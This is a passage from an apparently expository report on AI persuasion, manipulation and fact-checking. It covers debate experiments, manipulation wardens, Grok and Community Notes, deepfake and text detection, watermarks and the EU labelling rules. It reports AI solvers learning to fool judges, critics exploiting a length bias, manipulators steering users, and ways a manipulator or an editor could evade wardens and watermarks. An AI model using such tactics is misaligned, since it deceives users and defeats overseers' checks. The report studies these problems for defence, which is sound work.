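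Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, while training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The judge's longer reliability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

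This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's criticisms. In early runs without a limit, the criticisms grew longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but the criticisms were then sometimes too short to explain enough. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

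Rebuttals were more useful in training than in Elasky's tests. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, the solver learned more quickly to fool it, but adding a turn in which the solver answered the critic offset this. That seems plausible, since a flaw invented by the critic is most dangerous when nobody can reply to it.

### When an AI is trying to mislead

Conventional consultancy is the simplest test of whether people resist misleading help, because the consultant argues for a false answer half the time. Judges have done poorly on it. When Rahman's consultant argued for a false answer, only 49% of the judges who had started with the right answer kept it. Recchia and colleagues report that judges in Khan's experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

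In debates with assigned sides, one AI argues for a falsehood, so the gains in Rahman's and Carro's experiments are evidence of some resistance to deception. But an equally capable AI argued for the truth in both experiments, and the researchers did not test what happens when the honest AI is weaker or when both AIs cooperate to fool the judge. People who succeeded in Recchia's Study 1 often did so by catching the AI in a contradiction, and a competent deceiver would contradict itself less often.

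A debater's rhetoric can sway a verdict even when the opponent is honest. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The judges had not read the story. Both debaters had to keep to the story's facts, but in most debates one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. That side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

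The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. This probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one AI judge. On the other hand, they did not tailor the rhetoric to individual judges or train an AI to find what worked best. Honest debaters could use the rhetoric too, which might cancel the advantage, but skill at manipulation would still influence who wins.

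Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order could explain the difference, but there were only four mystery stories, and each kept the same order throughout, so two of the stories may just have been harder.

Noticing the manipulation may protect people. The roughly 30% who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges to the evidence. Judges who focused on physical evidence may have been better at the task anyway, so testing whether a checklist helps would require assigning it at random.

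## Can an AI adviser or fact-checker protect people from being misled?

Judges in debate experiments know that someone is trying to persuade them, but a person who asks a chatbot for investment advice may not. An assistant therefore has to notice the manipulation and warn the person before they decide. Davidson's plan for hardening human defences, mentioned at the start, is a way to train such an assistant.

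In this plan, a detector AI learns to recognise the tricks that a persuader AI uses on people. The persuader argues for statements that the developers already know to be true or false. After each round of training, it tries to persuade people who have the improved detector's help, so it has to look for new tricks. The rounds continue until the persuader stops finding any, and developers repeat the process for each new generation of AI.

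Developers could test the persuader on paid online workers, using settled facts from science or history. Davidson expects them to learn more from statements like those the AI makes in its real job, such as its reasons for writing code a certain way. The persuader would try to fool the AI's actual overseers, ideally without them knowing that the risk of deception had risen. He also wants developers to look for methods of persuasion that work much better for true claims than for false ones, such as deductive reasoning, and to reward AIs for using them. Success would increase the truth advantage, which Jones and colleagues found to be almost nil among people who were unsure.

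Davidson guesses that this might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as those they could supervise without it, but he doubts that it would work on a superintelligent AI. A detector of tricks would also miss an AI that tries to undermine a group by never saying anything good about it. To catch that, someone would have to compare what the AI says about different groups over many conversations.

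The research could do harm. Davidson calls it "gain of function" research, a term from biology for experiments that give a virus new abilities to study them, and he accepts that the tricks could leak before any defence is ready. One commenter on his post suggested that it might be best to record how hard the tricks were to find and then destroy them. Another thought that people might develop tools for mass deception anyway. Each commenter could be right about different tricks. A detector for flattery and false urgency gives criminals nothing new, but a previously unknown trick that works on nearly everyone would be dangerous to write down. Developers can't know in advance which kind they will find, which is a reason to start with familiar tricks that don't require a persuader AI.

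### Private warnings during a conversation

The warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested is an ordinary AI model with a short list of familiar tricks to look for, including false urgency, guilt and pressure that grows when the user resists. The researchers asked 120 people to make four decisions each and discuss every one with an AI. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the four decisions, chosen at random, and gave honest help in the other two. Some participants had a warden throughout and the rest had none. The manipulator was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

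People made the decision the manipulator wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. But when the AI was honest, the warden's warnings lowered the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. Nobody made these decisions without an AI, so some of the people who made the decision the manipulator wanted might have done so anyway.

| Decision | What the manipulator wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | Effect of the warden when the AI was honest |
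|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in one of three funds | The fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Some people worried too much about the worst case |
| Giving a coding agent access to files | Access to the whole home directory | 39 points | People often offered single files instead of a folder |
| Choosing a plan to pitch to a board | The risky plan | 38 points | More people chose the better plan |
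| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points (could be chance) | The warden mistook ordinary discussion for steering |

The warden may have done worst on hiring because there was little clear evidence of manipulation. A request for someone's entire home directory is visibly more than a website needs, and the warden said so. But an adviser who keeps raising doubts about a candidate might be manipulating the committee or just doing the job properly. The warden also wrongly accused an honest AI broker of steering because the broker kept emphasising one fund. It seems to have reacted largely to pressure and persistence, so it could flag an honest adviser who persists and miss a manipulator who is careful to avoid both.

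Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with weaker AIs playing the users. In the main comparison, a warden cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also made users 14.8 percentage points less likely to decide correctly when the other AI was honest. The warden's ability made little difference. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the user it protected, and 10.8% against one as capable as the manipulator.

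Explanations seem to make the warden's warnings more effective. In the simulations, manipulators succeeded 23 points less often when the warden explained its concern than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. It is unknown whether people respond the same way, since the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people are misled.

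The researchers did not adapt the manipulator to the warden. They don't tell it in their published instructions that a second AI is listening, and they report no test in which it practised against the warnings. A manipulator that knew about the warden could avoid obvious pressure, make its case more gradually, or tell the user early on that security software tends to overreact. So the fall from 65.4% to 30.4% shows how well a warden works against an opponent that isn't trying to get past it. The encouraging result for weak wardens has the same limit. Davidson's rounds of training would test this, because his persuader has to beat people who already have a detector.

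### When warnings are worth their cost

In 100 manipulative conversations, the warden prevented about 35 bad decisions. In 100 honest ones, it caused about 8.6. Let *m* be the share of conversations that are manipulative, and let *c* be how many times as costly it is to give in to manipulation as to reject good advice. The warden does more good than harm when

$$35.0\,c\,m > 8.6\,(1-m), \quad\text{or}\quad m > \frac{8.6}{8.6+35.0\,c}$$

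If both mistakes are equally harmful, warnings do more good than harm once about 20% of conversations are manipulative. If manipulation is ten times as harmful as the other mistake, the threshold falls to about 2.4%, or one conversation in 42. The table also shows two less favourable cases, one using the simulation results and the other assuming that an adapted manipulator halves the protection people get.

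| Case | Bad decisions prevented / caused per 100 conversations | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, manipulation ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 35.0 / 8.6 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Simulated users | 22.3 / 14.8 | 40% | 6.2% |
| Adapted manipulator (assumed) | 17.5 / 8.6 | 33% | 4.7% |

Manipulation in a fifth of all conversations is plausible for unexpected messages about money, but would be a very high rate for an assistant from a reputable company. Like other checks, a warden would probably do better if it stayed silent until someone was about to make a payment or grant a permission.

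These thresholds are rough. If the groups were equal in size, each row of the results by decision is based on about 30 manipulative conversations with a warden and 30 without. The calculation also counts every refusal of an honest request as a loss, although people who offered a coding agent one file instead of a folder may have lost nothing. In the other direction, it leaves out the loss of privacy.

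### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

A warden protects one person in one conversation, but many false claims reach people through public posts. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an early experiment on AI fact-checking of political headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

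AI fact-checking has since become common on X (formerly Twitter). Users reply to a post by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true, and Grok typically answers in public within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search tool with its own account on X, between February and September 2025.

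On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), used 188 posts and found a smaller gap, with 57.9% agreement for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Grok therefore agreed with the professionals nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but they disagreed so often that this is a weak test of accuracy. It is more informative to compare the two chatbots with each other. On 13.6% of the posts that both rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one of them was wrong each time.

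Chatbots check facts better when someone has already gathered the evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had difficulty predicting the ratings but did better when given selected evidence. Such evidence may not exist yet when news is moving fast. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes the chatbot's difficulties while recycled war videos and AI-made footage of fake strikes flooded social media.

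Readers often can't check Grok's answers because most come without a witness, in the sense used earlier. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

People are often willing to believe AI fact-checks. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that AI can undo a false belief it has just created, but contrasts with the experiment on headlines. The difference may be due to newer models or to the different experimental design. LSE USAPP (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans saw posts on a simulated social media feed, and suggests that AI fact-checks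 may be the best way to make them engage less with misinformation from their own side.

### AI-written notes and human votes

Grok's replies often reach only a few readers. X's other system, Community Notes, puts a correction under the post for everyone to see. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AIs write notes too, with only people rating them, and X began doing this in September 2025.

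*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Community Notes team's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. Human writers still matter, because 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI-written note.

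Raters' attention is scarce on Community Notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that the vast majority of notes never receive enough ratings for a verdict. AI-written notes took 304 ratings per displayed note, compared with 908 for human-written notes. The Community Notes team's AI saves ratings partly by predicting which posts are likely to earn a helpful note and by deleting its own notes when the first few ratings are poor. This is a good example of AI helping overseers keep up with a growing workload, since each human rating now produces more corrections.

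Community Notes still cover few of the posts that users want checked. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of these posts, and X displayed one on only 3.3%. The process is also slow, taking a median of about six hours for notes that got a verdict. AI-written notes took as long as human-written ones, because writing notes faster doesn't make people vote on them faster. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears, but by then many people have already seen the post.

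Community Notes also can't display a note confirming that a post is accurate, although contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that users questioned. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the questioned posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true. Confirming true claims matters because warnings about falsehoods can also make people doubt things that are true, as the warden did when it discouraged people from following good advice. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible.

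Two comparisons leave it unclear whether AI-written notes are better than human ones. R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones. This comparison favours the AIs, because they can write only about posts that users have already questioned, while people also write notes on posts that hardly anyone sees. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. But the human notes had usually come first and had collected more ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

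To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then did slightly better, with an average helpfulness score of 0.21 against 0.18. Raters across the political spectrum tended to prefer them, most clearly those in the centre. Raters praised their sources and neutral language. The AI's main fault was correcting things that needed no correction, such as jokes and opinions. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where it would have needed tools for recognising fakes.

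None of these figures measures whether the notes are true. Raters who criticised a note called it incorrect about as often for AI notes (24.0%) as for human notes (22.6%), so there's no sign that the AI was more accurate. Miller and colleagues trained one of their two writing models on what raters had found helpful in the past. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the same incentive taught a model to convince people without making it right more often. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree should stop notes that appeal to only one political side, but it does nothing against a plausible error that both sides believe. To find out how common such errors are, experts would need to check a random sample of displayed notes.

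### Trusting the adviser too much

An AI assistant's advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people judge whether sentences were accurate. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people with no help. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, in which case the human adds nothing. This is a concern for wardens, because their explanations seemed to be what made them effective.

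One remedy is to show people evidence without a verdict and let them reach their own. This might not be enough, since people in Recchia's experiment became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after doing their own research. Another remedy is to have people judge only the cases where the AI is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* examined how people did on cases where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Sending people only such cases makes sense when the AI's mistakes are honest and it can tell when it is unsure. But an AI could claim high confidence about the items it was being deceptive about, and no person would see them. The overseer would also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

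### Who chooses the adviser

Even an accurate adviser gives power to whoever runs it. The news outlet Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. An earlier Tow Center count in the Columbia Journalism Review also found eight AI accounts, which then wrote 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. Indicator described the operators as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. But the Community Notes team runs its own AI writer through several accounts, and by June that writer produced about half of the displayed notes, so X probably ran some of the eight accounts Indicator counted.

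The same company therefore runs the network, the largest writer of corrections, and the chatbot that answers users' questions. Its influence over the notes has limits. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that scores them, which let outsiders measure the AIs' share. Miller and colleagues have also released the code for their writer, which has to pass the same quality tests as anyone else's. People still decide which notes appear, although they can vote only on notes that someone chose to write. But nobody votes on Grok's replies before they appear.

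Letting people pick their own adviser avoids dependence on one company, but people who choose the fact-checker they expect to agree with will hear about fewer of their own mistakes. Renault and colleagues found that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite is true for Perplexity. When participants in their experiment knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity.

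A private warden gives users more choice, because they can get it from a company other than the one that makes the AI it monitors. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, was one of the two wardens that best balanced stopping manipulation with allowing good advice. Running the warden locally would also keep the conversation private. It is still unclear whether such a small model would work against a manipulator that had prepared for it.

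Chatbots may also be drawing people away from fact-checking. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project what would have happened to Community Notes without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below that projection. Something else may have caused part of the decline. If the chatbot did cause it, X would have more AI-written notes and fewer people to decide which ones should appear.

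## Can AI-made fakes be detected, or is proof of origin a better defence?

Li and Bakker's AI note-writer lacked tools for recognising AI-made fakes. One such tool is a detector, which searches an item for signs that AI made it. The alternative is provenance, where whoever makes a file attaches a verifiable record of its origin for viewers to check.

### What detectors look for

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, and it tends to choose likely ones. A detector can therefore run a passage through a language model and flag it if its words are unusually predictable. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that this method needs no training examples but works best with access to the model that wrote the passage. Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and AI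 writing, and they need new examples for each new model. A developer could also store everything its model writes and search for a close match to the passage, but that would mean keeping users' private conversations.

Detectors for images and video mostly rely on four kinds of cue, and Ho and colleagues argue that advances in generation are gradually removing all four.

| Cue | Why it has become less reliable |
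|---|---|
| Traces where a synthetic face meets a real background | Many newer generators draw the whole frame, so there is no join |
| Statistical patterns in an image's fine and coarse detail | Newer systems leave patterns that older detectors never saw |
| Flicker, or a face that drifts between frames | Newer video generators keep frames consistent |
| Unnatural blinking or gaze, or missing colour changes from blood flow | High-resolution generators can imitate them |

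Detection also assumes that the cues survive compression by social networks and video-call software. Help Net Security calls this assumption the least tested and most fragile.

Voice detectors grew out of anti-spoofing, which aims to stop recordings and synthetic voices from fooling systems that identify people by their speech. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, these detectors struggle with unfamiliar generators, even ones whose speech isn't very good. A detector might therefore accept a fake that a person would easily recognise.

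Training a detector rewards any feature that separates the fakes in the training set from the genuine recordings. If all the fakes came from ten generators, the detector can identify them by the quirks of those ten without learning what makes speech human. An eleventh generator with different quirks can then get past it, even if the result sounds crude.

### Tests on material found in use

Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC for short. A detector gives each item a score, and the user flags items that score above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine items flagged at every cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so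 guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images collected from social media and from users of detection platforms. The material came from 88 websites in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier test sets. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that lost half of a near-perfect score would do little better than chance.

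Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, according to the review of tests in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The review also reports that leading detectors did little better than chance on Chameleon, a set of images that had fooled people online.

Some of the gap between open-source and commercial detectors came from poor tuning. On the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, three open-source models scored between 61% and 69% even after further training, while the best commercial detector scored 82%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one of the three approaches to 81%, mainly by choosing better training settings. Nearly matching the best commercial detector therefore needn't be expensive. Both detectors still misjudge almost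 one image in five, and because the images date from 2024, their accuracy on the output of current generators remains untested here.

Ordinary handling of a file makes detection harder. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images and found that fewer than half had an AUC above 0.6. Basic changes such as JPEG compression significantly reduced performance. The test set comes from Sumsub, which sells identity checks and benefits when people worry about fakes, but researchers without that interest report the same weakness. *TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025) presents a set of 600,000 images that includes copies shared through three social networks, because many forensic tools ignore how compression by these networks affects the cues used to detect fakes.

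People don't necessarily fail where detectors do. In a test with images of faces, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found that fakes from more advanced generators were not always harder for people to spot. The researchers catalogued each generator's typical flaws and used the catalogue to train participants. Training improved their accuracy, and training on a particular generator's flaws helped more than general training. Human viewers therefore share some of the detector's problem, because the most useful training becomes obsolete when a new generator appears.

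### A limit on detecting text

Better training data can't help if AI text and human text are too similar. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can perform, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text. A rule that sorts texts into two piles, such as by whether they mention the weather, might put 50% of AI texts and 40% of human texts into the first pile, a difference of 0.1. TV is the largest difference that any such rule could produce. It is 0 if AI and human texts are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

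A detector is also a sorting rule. If it flags a share *f* of human texts, the share *d* of AI texts that it catches can't be larger than *f* + TV, or than 1. The area under that line gives the limit:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 between human and AI text, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The limit on the ROC curve is more informative in practice than the area under it. A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the TV, so a university that tolerated false accusations against 1% of honest students would catch at most 21% of AI-written essays.

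| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The theorem doesn't show which row describes current models. TV is hard to estimate from a limited number of texts, though Sadasivan and colleagues found some evidence that it shrinks as models become more advanced. That trend may not continue, because a model trained to give tidy, helpful answers may keep a distinctive style. But the theorem applies to any two sources of text, so if someone trained a model to imitate a group of writers, or even one person, the relevant TV would be between the model's text and theirs.

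### Judging an account instead of a post

The limit applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that an investigator often has many texts. For example, someone checking whether a program runs a social media account can collect hundreds of the account's posts.

Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of an AI's posts and 40% of people's, and the posts are otherwise indistinguishable. TV is then 0.2, and a single post is weak evidence of who wrote it. But in 100 independent posts, the AI would use the phrase about 60 times and a person about 40. Flagging every account that uses it more than 50 times would wrongly flag about 2% of people and miss about 3% of the AI accounts.

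Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two sources differ at all. The distance between collections of *n* texts approaches 1 exponentially as *n* grows. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{TV^2}$$

so halving the difference between AI and human writing means collecting about four times as many posts. Longer texts help for the same reason. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, considers the original result too pessimistic because it ignores both the number of texts and their length.

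The reply is convincing for propaganda networks that post all day, but much less so for a single essay, job application or email. It also assumes that one source wrote the whole collection. An account whose owner writes some posts and uses AI for the rest would be harder to classify, and an operator who keeps opening new accounts would never build up a long record. Both results are mathematical and assume an ideal detector that knows exactly how often each source produces each text. Real detectors have to estimate these frequencies, so they will do worse.

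### Examining the request and the conversation

Even a perfect detector of synthetic media might not prevent fraud, because its warning could come too late or the victim could ignore it. Ho and colleagues therefore want defenders to examine a caller's words and requests as well as the video and audio.

They illustrate this with an invented video call. Someone who appears to be the chief executive asks a finance employee to transfer money before the end of the day. The employee asks for the usual approval form, and the caller says that the board wants to skip the normal process. When the employee offers to check with the finance director, the caller replies that there is no time. Ho and colleagues would ask three things about such a call:

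- Does the speaker have the authority to make this request, and can someone outside the call confirm it?
- Does the conversation fit the usual procedure, or does the caller contradict themselves and avoid questions?
- Is the caller combining pressure tactics such as authority, urgency and secrecy, and increasing the pressure when the employee hesitates?

This call does badly on all three, and none of the answers depends on how realistic the face looks. But real executives are sometimes in a hurry too, and normal conversation differs between countries and companies. Ho and colleagues present their method as a proposal and have not shown that people would label calls consistently or that it prevents more fraud than media detection alone. Help Net Security also points out that an attacker who imitates a normal business call well enough would leave nothing to find.

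An independent identity check is probably the most dependable defence. In a 2026 case in Japan that Ho and colleagues describe, a job applicant suspected of using a deepfake withdrew when the company required them to attend in person, and later checks linked the submitted identity to a real executive. A personal question similarly stopped the Ferrari fraud. Such checks don't get weaker as synthetic faces improve, because they don't rely on appearance to establish who is speaking. Watermarks and signed provenance are meant to provide a similar check for files.

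### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. One common method for text works like this:

1. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The program makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a green token.
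3. To check a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. A person who has never seen the lists will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 75%. A marked text of 200 tokens would contain about 150 green ones, and the chance of an unmarked text reaching 150 is less than one in a billion. But about one in fifty unmarked texts of 20 tokens would have 15 or more green tokens by chance, so watermarks are of little use for short messages.

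Sadasivan and colleagues report that an early version of this method caught 99.8% of AI texts, with a 1% false alarm rate, in a test against news articles written by people. Their limit on detectors does not rule this out, because the watermark is designed to make AI text differ more from human text.

Anthropic has announced that its future Claude models will watermark their text (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The watermark indicates how likely it is that Claude helped write a text, but it can't be traced to a person or conversation. Some critics object that interfering at all with a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code on marking AI content, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with major providers, the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150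 words.

Other developers plan their own watermarks, so a reader who doesn't know which AI might have written a text would need to run several tests. If ten tests each had a false alarm rate of 1%, almost 10% of human texts would be flagged by at least one. To keep false alarms down, each test would need a much stricter cut-off than a test used alone, so detection would again work better on longer texts.

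A watermark is also informative only when it is present. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that watermarking could prevent misuse only if all the major text generators used it, since people could otherwise avoid the mark by switching to a different model. Changing a text after it is generated can weaken the watermark's pattern. An outsider who learned enough about the pattern might also imitate it, making a person's writing appear to come from an AI.

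### How signed provenance works

A watermark is usually meant to reveal that an AI made something. A signature can do that too, but it can also show that a file came from a particular camera or news organisation. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records go by the name of Content Credentials. In outline:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of what it did, such as the time of a photograph or the model that produced an image.
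2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate comes with the signature and identifies the key's owner.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If someone has altered the file or the record, the check fails.
5. An editing program that changes the file can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, so a viewer can follow the file's history.

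Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to forge one without the secret key. Some signatures rely on the difficulty of factoring the product of two huge primes, as discussed earlier. A detector is at a disadvantage because it has to recognise every new kind of fake, while its opponent needs only one that gets through. Signatures give the defender the advantage instead, because a forger has to break the mathematics or steal the key, and a better image generator doesn't help with either.

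Valid signatures don't help viewers judge unsigned files. According to Ho and colleagues, re-encoding a file or capturing it from a screen can remove its record of origin. Ordinary users often do both, so many genuine files will reach viewers without proof of origin.

How suspicious a viewer should be of an unsigned photograph depends on how many genuine ones keep their signatures. Suppose people see 1,000 genuine photographs and 100 fakes, and no fake has a valid camera signature.

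| Genuine photographs that arrive with a valid signature | Chance that an unsigned photograph is fake |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 95% | 67% |

As long as few photographs carry signatures, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. Even if all 1,000 had signatures but sharing removed half of them, the chance that an unsigned photograph was fake would be only 17%. Adoption therefore has to include social networks and messaging services as well as cameras.

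Even a correctly signed file can mislead. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, and someone can post a genuine video of one war with a caption about another. Provenance can help with the second problem if the record survives, because viewers can check the recording date, but it won't help those who trust the signature without reading the date.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires some of this marking. It places separate duties on providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of generators already on the market four more months to meet one of their duties.

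| Who | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of new generators of text, images, audio or video | Put a machine-readable mark in the output | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | The same mark | 2 December 2026 |
| Deployers | Visibly label deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that nobody has properly reviewed | 2 August 2026 |

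From 2 December 2026, the marking duty applies to both old and new generators. Unmarked material will still circulate, because the law doesn't require anyone to label content from before August, and older systems could lawfully produce unmarked content during the transition. The duty also has an exception for standard editing. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives translation, minor cropping and colour correction as examples.

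Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose final version the Commission announced in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). Violations of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The rules also cover companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output within it. The Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* reports that China, South Korea, India and some US states have begun to develop or enforce their own rules.

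These rules should make marks much more common, but they will work least well against people determined to deceive. Fraudsters won't add a visible label, so their main obstacle is the mark that the provider puts in the file. They can avoid it by using a generator whose provider ignores the law. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything, although a compliant provider will still have marked the file.

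Most viewers can benefit from the marks only if social networks read them. Hamit reports that Meta shows an "AI Info" label when it detects a standard signal or a user discloses the use of AI, and that TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos. TikTok's figure shows that labelling is possible on a large scale, but not what share of AI-made videos went unlabelled. Google, which has signed the code, warned that overlapping labels and notices could confuse people.

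### Made by AI does not mean false

An AI label describes how an item was made, not whether it is true. Many Community Notes corrections are AI-written, and some of them accurately correct false posts by people. An advertiser can use an AI-generated picture of a real product without misleading anyone. But a person can write a lie without AI, and a genuine photograph can support a false story.

The European rules on text illustrate the difference. A deployer doesn't have to label an AI-written article on public affairs if a person has reviewed it and taken editorial control. A superficial check of spelling or grammar doesn't count as a review, but a reviewer could still approve something false. The exception makes sense in a law about who is responsible for a text, but a missing label doesn't mean that anyone has confirmed the facts.

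Labels could also mislead people into disregarding accurate content. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whose comments Uuk summarises, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. That may be a reasonable reaction to a fake eyewitness video, but if people reacted the same way to an accurate public health notice with an AI-made illustration, fewer of them would receive useful information.

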